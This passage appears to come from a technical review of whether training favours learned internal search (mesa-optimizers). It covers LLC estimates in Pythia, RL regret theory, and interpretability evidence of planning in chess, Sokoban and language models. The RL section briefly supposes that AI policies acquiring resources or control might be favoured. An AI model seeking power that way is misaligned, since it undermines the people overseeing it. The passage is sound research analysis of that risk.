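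The Pythia compression study used a different sampler, which adapts the step size to each weight, and Ji and colleagues did not test its exact settings. But its estimates raise the same suspicion. If the loss is the usual average per token, then at nβ = 30 an estimate of 100 means that the loss rose by 3.3 nats on average, and an estimate of 240 means that it rose by 8 nats, which would take a reasonably good language model most of the way to random guessing. The rounding experiments avoid this problem because they limit the rise to 0.5 nats. They also found that models become more sensitive with training, which makes it more likely that something real increased. However, a better model starts from a lower loss, so the same disturbance could raise its loss more without any change in degeneracy.

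### What a rising coefficient means for the claim

If the increase is real, Pythia's training looks like a long series of moves to more accurate, more complex solutions, which is consistent with the slow improvement seen in scaling laws.

At these sizes, networks generally become less degenerate as training runs get larger, so more data does not simply favour degeneracy overall.

The narrower claim about optimizers could still be true, because the total λ can rise while one part of it falls. In the earlier example with 1,000 tasks, a search module with a λ of 3,000 replaced heuristics whose combined λ was 5,000. If the network also learned facts that added 10,000 to λ in the same period, the total would rise by 8,000. The whole-model curve would look the same if no search had formed and the facts had added only 8,000.

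A fall in the LLC would also be ambiguous, because a low LLC does not necessarily indicate generality. In the in-context regression experiments, networks that had memorised only a few tasks had lower LLC estimates than networks that used the general method.

### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Researchers can tell which mechanism a change in geometry belongs to only by measuring parts of the network whose functions are already known. Ji and colleagues did this with a model that reads a string of nested brackets, of up to four types, and has to close the most recent one still open. The textbook solution is to keep a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when it is closed. This is a general algorithm for nested brackets, but it involves no search.

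Pythia-1B has learned the task only partly. At the final checkpoint, its top prediction is the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its mistakes are opening brackets, which are usually legal too. When the choice is limited to the four closing brackets, it is right 86% of the time.

The researchers first found the circuit without using geometry. They switched off each of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, the layers that process each token separately) and traced how the rest depended on one another. They assigned 26 components to five stages. These stages encode the token, update the stack, read the type of bracket needed, turn it into a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction. To test this, they deleted only the part of the signal that seemed to carry the stack. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting random parts of the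 same size left it at about 60%.

To measure the geometry, they avoided the standard sampler and kept every displacement small enough to preserve the predictions. At that scale, the loss is almost perfectly quadratic, so the formula for stiff and soft directions gives the whole estimate. When nβ/γ is small, the estimate is proportional to the total curvature, the sum of h over all directions. When nβ/γ is large, each direction that the data constrain adds nearly 1/2 to the estimate.

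They calculated both quantities for every component at all 154 checkpoints. They then tested whether changes in a component's geometry between consecutive checkpoints correlated with changes in how much the predictions depended on that component, which they measured by setting its output to zero. A third measure was the curvature from scaling the component's output slightly up or down. The table gives the median correlations after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step, and also for total curvature in the case of the second and third measures.

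| Change in | All 144 components | 26 in the circuit | 118 others | Compared with the model-wide trend instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Curvature from scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The headline correlation of 0.51 is for total curvature, not the LLC, and it is weak evidence about individual components. When the researchers replaced each component's effect with the median effect across the model (last column), the correlation barely changed. Curvature and causal importance tend to rise and fall together throughout the network, and only a small part of the relationship is specific to each component.

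The third measure is very specific, but it nearly repeats the causal test because both rescale an output. The third measure scales it up and down by at most 0.25%, while the causal test scales it down to zero.

The count is the closest of the three to λ. It followed causal importance moderately well for components outside the circuit, but the correlation was only 0.09 for those inside it, where it mattered most. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain. For example, suppose the output is sθ plus noise of variance 1, and training has set θ to 1. Then λ is 1/2 for any nonzero s, while setting θ to zero raises the expected loss by s²/2 nats. If s grows from 1 to 3, that increase goes from 0.5 to 4.5 nats. If a search mechanism formed early and then gradually took over from heuristics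 in this way, its own λ might not change.

The count also never plateaued, as it would have if λ were well defined. Each tenfold increase in nβ/γ between 10⁴ and 10⁶ multiplied it by about four, and above 10⁶ it grew even faster. The curvatures have no gap between stiff and soft directions. Vaintrob warned about this situation in the low-rank example, and here it occurs in a language model's loss. The measured complexity of a component therefore depends on the temperature chosen, and a ranking at one temperature may not hold at another.

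Even the direction of change can depend on the units. For the MLP in the third layer, total curvature fell from 2.80 to 0.51 over training when the researchers measured displacements relative to the size of the final weights, but rose from 0.13 to 0.51 when they used the size of the weights at each checkpoint. The true λ does not depend on the units, but every practical estimate uses a finite temperature, at which the units affect the result.

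The eight heads in the first layer compensate for one another, so switching off all of them did far more damage than the eight individual effects combined. Their joint LLC estimate was 5.8% lower than the sum of their individual estimates, which is the direction expected if redundancy lowers λ. The size of the difference means little, because at the settings used the estimate was nearly proportional to total curvature, and the heads' joint total curvature always equals the sum of their individual totals.

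The results come from one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates for the model's components had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the causal test results. On brackets in ordinary text the correlation was only 0.16, though the researchers had not established which circuit the model uses there. A different choice of units raised the correlations to 0.86 and 0.56.

The standard sampler was somewhat useful despite its large displacements. Over training, its estimates tracked how easily a linear readout could recover the distance to the last open bracket from the model's internal state, with a median correlation of 0.46. None of the local measures did this. But changes in the sampler's estimates between neighbouring checkpoints did not correlate with changes in the readout's performance, so the estimates could not be used to determine when the information appeared.

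### A reward model with nine billion parameters

The largest model in this line of work is a reward model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) built from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters. A reward model scores answers, and developers can use the scores to train a chatbot. *Patterning in Practice* measured the model's susceptibilities to the training data, as in *Patterning*, rather than following λ, but it used the same kind of sampling around the trained weights.

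Reward models often learn to score longer or more elaborately formatted answers higher. To weaken this bias, Wang and colleagues estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training comparisons would affect the loss on three sets of test questions. In the easy set, the better answer is also the longer or more formatted one. In the normal set, the styles match, and in the hard set, the worse answer has the more elaborate style. They then retrained the model with weights chosen to lower the loss on the hard set and raise it on the easy set.

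Accuracy on the hard set rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and accuracy on the easy set fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, so the overall score hardly changed. A simpler scheme that weighted comparisons by length alone did much worse, so the susceptibilities contained information beyond length. The researchers also reused the weights to train Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, which raised accuracy on the hard set by 16.0 and 13.6 points. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the gain was only 2.8 points.

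The one bad side effect was that accuracy dropped from 96.3% to 52.2% on easy questions where the model should prefer a full answer to a refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of comparisons in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Limiting the weights on that class recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy.

This is the best evidence so far that sampling near a large model's weights can yield something useful, though the researchers say they lack good theoretical control over how their samples relate to the true posterior. The changes they made were also too large for the linear theory behind the method to apply, so the method's success with changes that large is an empirical finding. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors.

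The experiment does not test whether degeneracy selects the general solution. The new weights changed which answers the training data favoured, and the researchers also swapped the preferred and rejected answers in about 5% of the comparisons. These changes made the length heuristic less accurate on the training data, which is enough to explain why the model relied on it less.

### Telling general from specialised mechanisms

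We cannot tell from a whole-model LLC whether a network has replaced heuristics with search. Other things the network has learned also affect the LLC, and the change from this replacement would be too small to detect. If a frontier model had a λ of one billion, a reduction of 2,000 would be two parts in a million. The estimates for Pythia are in the hundreds and vary with the sampler's settings.

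A useful measurement would compare two mechanisms, one general and one specialised, that perform the same task equally well. Researchers would first identify the mechanisms by intervening on the network, and confirm which was which from behaviour on tasks missing from training. They would then vary only the weights of each mechanism, using data from the shared task and changes small enough to leave the predictions intact. They would need to use the same units for both mechanisms and repeat the measurement over a wide range of nβ, because the complexity penalty in the free energy accumulates over the whole range.

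They would also need to measure all the parts of each mechanism together. Coupled components have a lower joint λ than the sum of their separate values, and the difference should be largest for a set of overlapping heuristics.

Ji and colleagues meet the first requirement with a circuit in a real language model, established independently of its geometry. They tracked the circuit as it grew but did not identify a competing set of bracket heuristics whose λ they could compare with the circuit's.

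## Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further, often by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. RL rewards results rather than prediction, so it is a natural place to expect internal search. It also requires a different version of the free-energy formula.

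### Regret in place of loss

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues derive that version in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. Their agent follows a policy, a network with weights w that gives each possible action a probability. An episode is one attempt at the task, and the regret G(w) is the best achievable average reward minus the policy's own average reward. If n counts episodes, the free energy of the region around a solution is

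F = nG + λ log n + terms that grow more slowly than log n

Here λ is measured on regret instead of loss, and crossovers between solutions work as before.

Regret, unlike loss, has no natural unit, so Elliott and colleagues turn it into a probability by assuming, as some work in control theory does, that probability falls exponentially with cost. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the best policy and every λ unchanged, but the crossover would come more than ten times sooner. The theorem also requires that no episode earns more reward than the best average achievable from its starting point. A maze with fixed walls meets this condition, but a lottery doesn't, because a winning ticket pays more than any policy earns on average.

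### Data that depend on the policy

In pretraining, the text doesn't depend on the model's weights, so the same dataset can be used to evaluate any setting of them. In reinforcement learning, the episodes depend on the agent's policy, so the average reward in old episodes doesn't estimate the average reward under a new policy.

Elliott and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling. They weight each episode's regret by the episode's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The result is right on average but can be extremely noisy. For an episode of 1,000 tokens, the weight is about 21,000 if the new policy makes each token 1% more likely, and 0.00004 if it makes each token 1% less likely. Developers often limit such extreme weights, but the essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that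 this brings back bias.

If a policy would act quite differently from what was recorded in every episode, its weights are near zero. Its estimated regret is therefore near zero too, however badly it would perform, until the data include episodes like those it would produce. The proof also assumes that episodes are independent, but in real training each policy depends on the outcomes of earlier episodes.

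*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) avoids importance weights. Adding suitable random noise to the model's score for each possible token, then picking the highest total, gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The paper draws all the noise in advance, so the noise distribution doesn't depend on the policy, and the output is a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the weights. A small change in the weights can abruptly change the chosen token, so this function doesn't meet the smoothness conditions behind λ. The paper doesn't need those conditions because it measures complexity by description length.

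### A mouse that learns to find cheese

Elliott and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated mouse in an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and in the main example the reward shrinks by 2% with each extra step. In 40% of episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it is equally likely to be anywhere. There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. The table gives the average LLC estimates for 25 networks.

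| Stage | What the policy does | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, ignoring the cheese | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is | 329 |

Regret stayed nearly level within each stage. Between stages, it dropped sharply while the LLC jumped, a pattern Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". The last policy is both the most general and the most complex, and it replaces the earlier ones because it gets more reward, which is the opposite of what the claim about optimizers requires.

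The gradual fall in the LLC late in stage 3 is more favourable to the claim. It occurred in every run, although the policy barely changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret it as training settling on simpler representations of the same policy, as expected in the equal-loss case. But they did not examine whether the network was planning, so the fall could equally reflect heuristics becoming simpler.

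The timing of the first switch gives mixed support. A simple linear rule fits it very well (R² = 0.993) and puts the switch at about 740 training steps if the reward shrinks by 3% per step, compared with 990 at 2%. The formula predicts an earlier switch when the reward shrinks faster, because detours then lose more reward and the regret gap widens. But larger gaps also produce stronger gradients, so the result doesn't require a Bayesian explanation. The switch also came later when the cheese was away from the corner more often, even though Elliott and colleagues expect such episodes to increase the incentive to leave stage 1. A change in λ might account for this.

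Elliott and colleagues also suggest how the formula might lead to power-seeking. Across many environments, a policy of first acquiring resources or control may be simpler than a tailored policy for each one, so the posterior might give it more weight even if it gets less reward. This is similar to the claim about optimizers, but if the tailored policies get more reward, the posterior will shift towards them after enough episodes.

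### The pretrained model as a prior

Fine-tuning a language model starts from a network that already has strong preferences. If RL only maximised reward, the ideal result would be a model that always gives its highest-scoring output. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average log of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the new model's outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that with a penalty of strength β the best possible model is

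π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

where π₀(x) is the pretrained model's probability of output x and r(x) is its reward. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose a pretrained model uses a familiar shortcut in half its attempts at a problem and a systematic search in one attempt in a million. If both earn the same reward, the shortcut remains 500,000 times as likely as the search, whatever the value of β. If the search earns a reward of 1 and the shortcut earns 0, the shortcut is still about 23 times as likely at β = 0.1, but the search is about 970 times as likely at β = 0.05. Degeneracy does not affect these odds. Neither does the number of episodes, because more training brings the model closer to the target distribution without changing that distribution.

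The prior here is over outputs, so it can't distinguish two mechanisms that write the same text. That requires a prior over weights, centred on the pretrained network, which affects the constant C. Suppose a search mechanism earns the same reward as the heuristics and has a λ lower by 40, but is far enough from the pretrained weights that C is 1,000 nats. Its advantage from degeneracy would outweigh C only after about 72 billion episodes. After a million, that advantage would be about 550 nats. Elliott and colleagues note that changing the prior can delay a transition or remove it.

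Leaving out the explicit KL penalty may not matter much. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models without a penalty and found that RL still kept them closer to the original model, in KL divergence, than supervised fine-tuning that performed equally well on the new task. RL adjusts the probabilities of outputs the model already produces, so it tends to find a nearby solution when several would work. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that RL tends to preserve old abilities because it trains on the model's own outputs, rather than because of the KL penalty.

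### How much evidence the rewards contain

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit on average, so a million episodes carry at most a million bits, or about 690,000 nats. Raising λ by one requires log n nats, which is 13.8 at a million episodes, so the scores could support an increase in λ of at most about 50,000. If only 1% of attempts pass, each score carries about 0.08 bits on average, and the limit drops to about 4,000.

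DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, was trained on 5.3 million episodes, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. By the same calculation, these episodes could offset an increase of about 240,000.

This budget is very rough because regret is not a log-likelihood. Multiplying the rewards by ten would multiply the evidence in the regret formula by ten without adding any information. The lower-order terms can also cancel much of λ log n. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* stresses that the number of bits is only a ceiling on what the model could learn. On very long tasks, that ceiling can be below one bit per million tokens generated.

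Even so, the budget doesn't rule out building a modest search module, such as the one in the earlier made-up example, with a λ of 2,000. In practice, useful changes can be far smaller. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained only 13 numbers that adjust its weights. RL on school maths problems raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. The RL training involved 90,000 attempts, but the 13 numbers take up only 208 bits.

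Specifying a new search algorithm would probably take more than 208 bits, but 208 bits could easily be enough to make the model use one it already has. Morris and colleagues caution that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

Zhu and colleagues use the small size of such updates to prove guarantees about accuracy on new problems of the same kind. Their bound depends on the compressed size of the change from the pretrained model, so mechanisms the pretrained model already has add nothing to it. For example, with a 100-bit update and 10,000 training problems, accuracy on new problems would be at most about 6.4 percentage points below the measured accuracy, with 95% confidence, given enough attempts at each problem. In four domains, their lower bounds on accuracy exceeded the base models' accuracy by 9–51%.

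### Whether RL builds mechanisms or selects them

Ordinary RL changes far more than 13 parameters. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) found that training changed 5–30% of the parameters across ten models and seven algorithms, which is at least 350 million in a model with seven billion. The changes were spread over nearly all the weight matrices and were nearly full-rank. Changes this extensive could encode a new mechanism, but many of them may be unnecessary. Thinking Machines found that training a three-million-parameter add-on to a Llama model worked as well as training all eight billion of the model's own parameters.

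Other forms of fine-tuning also seem to rely heavily on what the model can already do. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) added one learned vector to each layer, the same for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, the same gain as a standard method with far more parameters. Since the vectors are constant, any difference between the answers to two inputs must come from computations in the original model. The experiments did not use RL, however, and a shared adjustment was less adequate for tasks with an arbitrary rule the model could not have known, such as a cipher.

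In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to pretrained weights to look for better models nearby. The share of random changes that improved performance on a given task rose with model size, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Selecting the best 50 changes and combining the resulting models' answers by vote mostly matched or beat RL. If one random change in a hundred is good enough, finding it takes only about 4.6 nats of information.

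But *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reports similar or larger gains on most reasoning tasks without changing any weights. The method adds random biases to the model's final token scores and uses the same kind of selection and voting. The original gains are therefore weak evidence that different mechanisms lie close to the pretrained weights.

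The sharpest dispute is over whether RL lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with many. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, whereas training on a stronger model's outputs can add them. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also concludes that current methods mostly preserve the range of solutions the base model can reach.

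*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that a base model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. When the scoring also required correct reasoning, RL-trained models scored higher than base models at every number of attempts. But lucky guesses probably don't explain all of the earlier result. Yue and colleagues checked 25 hard school maths problems by hand and found that the base model had produced valid reasoning for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing rarely passes all the tests.

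*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that new attention heads emerge during post-training, which is more direct evidence that training builds new mechanisms. A base model that answers correctly once in 1,024 attempts may not use the same mechanism as an RL-trained model that succeeds every time.

Making existing steps more reliable can also extend what a model can do. If a base model gets each step right 75% of the time, it completes a 20-step solution in about 0.3% of attempts and will probably succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model that gets 99% of steps right succeeds in 82% of attempts. With 200 steps, the base model would need about 10²⁵ attempts, while the improved model still succeeds 13% of the time. RL could therefore make much longer tasks possible without adding a new mechanism, even if benchmarks with short solutions show no new abilities.

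The experiments mostly support selection when training is short and the base model is already capable. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training or tasks with many rounds of interaction might produce new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base. Standard RL has trouble doing this because there is no successful attempt to reinforce when the model never solves a problem.

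Developers can also supply the missing behaviour before RL begins. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, this is one purpose of "mid-training", which trains a model to predict text resembling the behaviour RL will later reward. This gives a signal on every token, so it can teach much more than pass-or-fail scores can. A search mechanism could therefore form during pretraining or mid-training and become prominent only after RL, because it earns more reward.

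## What has been found inside trained networks

To check directly whether a network performs search, interpretability researchers can read its internal activity and change that activity to see how the output responds. The clearest evidence of search comes from small networks that play games, where the rules of the game determine what a good plan is. In language models, researchers have found planning that extends over at most one line of verse, along with many narrow rules.

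### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the program. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters and 15 layers. It picks a move in a single pass and keeps a separate internal state for each of the 64 squares. To find positions that simple rules would not solve, the researchers kept only the roughly 22,500 puzzles that this network gets right and a weaker one gets wrong.

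In a typical puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on the third move, counting both sides' moves. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its internal state for one square into its run on the original board. Copying the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Every other square, except the altered square and the first move's destination, had less than a third of that effect on average. A simple readout of the network's internal state also predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when applied to an untrained copy.

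The rook's square would also matter if the network had merely memorised many short combinations, such as a knight sacrifice followed by a rook mate. One experiment makes this less likely. The network has attention heads that follow the legal moves of one type of piece. When Jenner and colleagues stopped these heads from passing on what the piece could do after the third move, the log odds of the top move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. The network therefore seems to work out some consequences from general rules of movement. But the experiments followed a single line of play, so they did not show the network comparing options, which internal search requires.

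Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that information about the fifth and seventh moves also affected the same network's choice, though the seventh seemed close to its limit. On 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other. This is better evidence of search, but the mechanism varied a great deal between types of position, presumably more than a general search procedure would. The attention head that mattered most when the opponent captured on the square of the first move was less important in other positions, and in two types of position no single head mattered much.

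Look-ahead also does not always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the top-ranked move at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. All the signs of look-ahead were present, although a readout of the third move was somewhat less accurate than on solved puzzles (79% against 90%). The final layers had shifted towards safer moves. When the researchers pushed the network's activity in the opposite direction, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

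Some of these intermediate answers may come from a simple heuristic that favors sacrifices and checks. In puzzles where look-ahead was clearly present and the correct move still ranked first just before the final layer, cutting one connection important for look-ahead displaced the move from first place only 29.9% of the time. Still, the results suggest that look-ahead and heuristics coexist in one trained network and that the heuristics can override look-ahead. The claim about optimizers assumes instead that one replaces the other.

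A newer Leela network, BT4, has similar blind spots. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which White can give checkmate in one move with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Removing a white pawn that had nothing to do with the checkmate raised the queen move's probability to 91.7%. A procedure that tried each move and checked the result would find the checkmate with or without that pawn.

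Lin and colleagues broke the network's computation into simpler parts, called features, and found that the features behind its two most likely moves overlapped by only 7%. They interpret this as parallel reasoning about the two moves, and they found look-ahead again in another case. But separate heuristics for each move would also produce little overlap. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that many features in another chess transformer correspond to tactical patterns such as forks and pins. These are heuristics by most definitions, though a network that searches would also need something like them to judge positions.

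Chess is a favourable case for finding search. Leela's developers trained the network to match the choices of an engine that searches, so imitating the results of look-ahead directly lowers the loss. If look-ahead formed because it predicts those choices better, its greater accuracy is enough to explain it, without appealing to degeneracy.

### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a maze onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning to play the game, with no built-in model of what its moves will do. The network has three layers and runs them three times before each move.

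In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple readouts to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next enter it and which way a box would next leave it. Together, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they improve when the agent has extra time before moving.

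To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity to favour the long one. In the last layer, this worked 98.8% of the time for the agent's own path and 80.6% for a box's path. Alterations in random directions worked 27.8% and 4.1% of the time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had earlier studied the same kind of network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) and found that the plan predicts actions about 50 steps ahead. The agent sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

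The most detailed account comes from Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, who traced the plan to the weights. The network's internal state consists of 96 grids, or channels, laid over the board. In 59 of them, high activity on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. The plan develops as follows:

- Some weights start short path segments next to boxes, targets and the agent.
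- Others extend each segment by a square at a time, straight ahead or around a corner.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which travels back along a segment and erases it.
- Where two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers found the same kinds of mechanism in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

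Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, the term Hubinger and colleagues use for a learned system that is itself an optimizer. The network performs internal search by the definition used here, because it generates alternatives, discards those that fail and selects among the rest. One could still object that it only applies local rules for spreading activity across a grid and never scores a complete plan. The choice between two routes mostly depends on which connects to the target first, so the preference for short routes is a side effect of how the paths grow.

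The Sokoban network isn't a general-purpose optimizer, because all of its planning machinery serves one kind of goal. Its reach is limited even within Sokoban, since networks trained on 10-by-10 boards could solve a 40-by-40 level only after researchers made the path-extending weights 40% stronger. The architecture also lets the network search with unusually few weights, because it applies the same weights at every square and, unlike a standard transformer, runs the same layers several times before each move. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a non-recurrent network and in an agent playing a simplified Pac-Man game, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

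### Planned words in language models

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from rhyming. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and changing that feature altered both the final word and the words leading up to it. Anthropic cautions that the method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

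Choosing a word in advance is a kind of planning, but it may not involve search, which would also require comparing that word with others. The results also depend heavily on what counts as a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires that an internal representation of a future word both cause the model to produce that word and shape the text before it to fit. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must already represent "accountant" to write "an" instead of "a".

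Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it. Switching off the features for the word the model planned to write next made "an" less likely. Rhyming couplets gave weaker evidence of planning, even in the 14-billion-parameter model. When the researchers changed the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the second line ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words in between led up to it no better than the original words did.

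*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether models settle on a rhyme at the line break, as Haiku seemed to. In the largest models of three families, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. Replacing that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme changed Gemma-3-27B's rhyme 63% of the time at the most effective layer, although the test used only five pairs of prompts and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. The replacement had almost no effect in every other model, including Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. Those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when it was needed and did not use the information at the line break.

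Results for smaller models are mixed. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) also found, across 8,640 generated lines, that the line break had no influence on the rhyme in the open models it tested. It could not rule out that planning appears only in much larger models, or that its tools fail to detect the plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B improvises its rhymes, and switches between planning and improvising from one token to the next on programming problems. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports some planning even in the smallest models it considered, but its evidence includes steering the rhyme, which would meet only the first of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

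Hanna and Ameisen also offer an explanation that counts against the claim about optimizers. They found different mechanisms for different planning tasks, and suggest that models acquire these "piecemeal planning abilities" separately, each when it is common and important enough to the loss. They think planning takes substantial resources to implement, so models may learn it only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce the loss. That would be a move from a simple solution to a more complex and accurate one.

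### In-context learners as optimizers

In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers doing linear regression from examples in their input are running an optimization algorithm. The arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Suppose a learner predicts y as w · x, starts with w = 0 and takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error over the examples. With a step size of η, its prediction for a new x is

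prediction = η · Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

An attention layer without its usual normalisation can compute this sum in one pass, and additional layers can take further steps. But the formula also describes a much simpler rule of adding up the past answers, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one.

Taufeeque and colleagues accept that such a network may be minimizing the regression loss but say this isn't agentic behaviour. Jenner and colleagues call it algorithmically quite distinct from look-ahead, and note that many studies in this area examine behaviour rather than mechanisms. The network improves one estimate by a fixed procedure and has a single built-in objective, so it is an optimizer only in a narrow sense. The general method also doesn't always last, as Carroll and colleagues showed with their regression networks.

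### Where researchers found heuristics instead

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that language models do sums with a "bag of heuristics", a large set of neurons that each respond to a narrow pattern. One neuron in layer 30, for example, responds to answers between 4 and 6 and most strongly promotes the tokens 5, 005 and 05.

A few such rules can cover many answers when combined. Ten rules for the last digit and a hundred rules that each cover a range of ten consecutive numbers would be enough to pick out any answer below 1,000. Whether to call this a bag of heuristics or an algorithm is partly a matter of taste. The networks that learned modular addition also combine several partial results, and researchers treat their method as the general solution. This matters for the claim about optimizers because search may have to compete with overlapping rules like these, which are much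 more compact than a table of separate answers.

A model can also predict well without learning the laws behind its data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests what a model has learned by giving it a small amount of new data and observing how it extrapolates. A model that predicted planetary orbits accurately showed no tendency towards Newtonian mechanics, and its predictions of the forces followed a nonsensical law. Extending an orbit doesn't require knowing the force, so the model may not have needed Newton's law in training. If so, two mechanisms fit the training data equally well, and the model did not learn the more general one.

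Graph search is the most direct test of whether transformers can learn to search. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* found that small transformers had trouble with larger graphs, even though the number of vertices their learned method could search grew exponentially with the number of layers.

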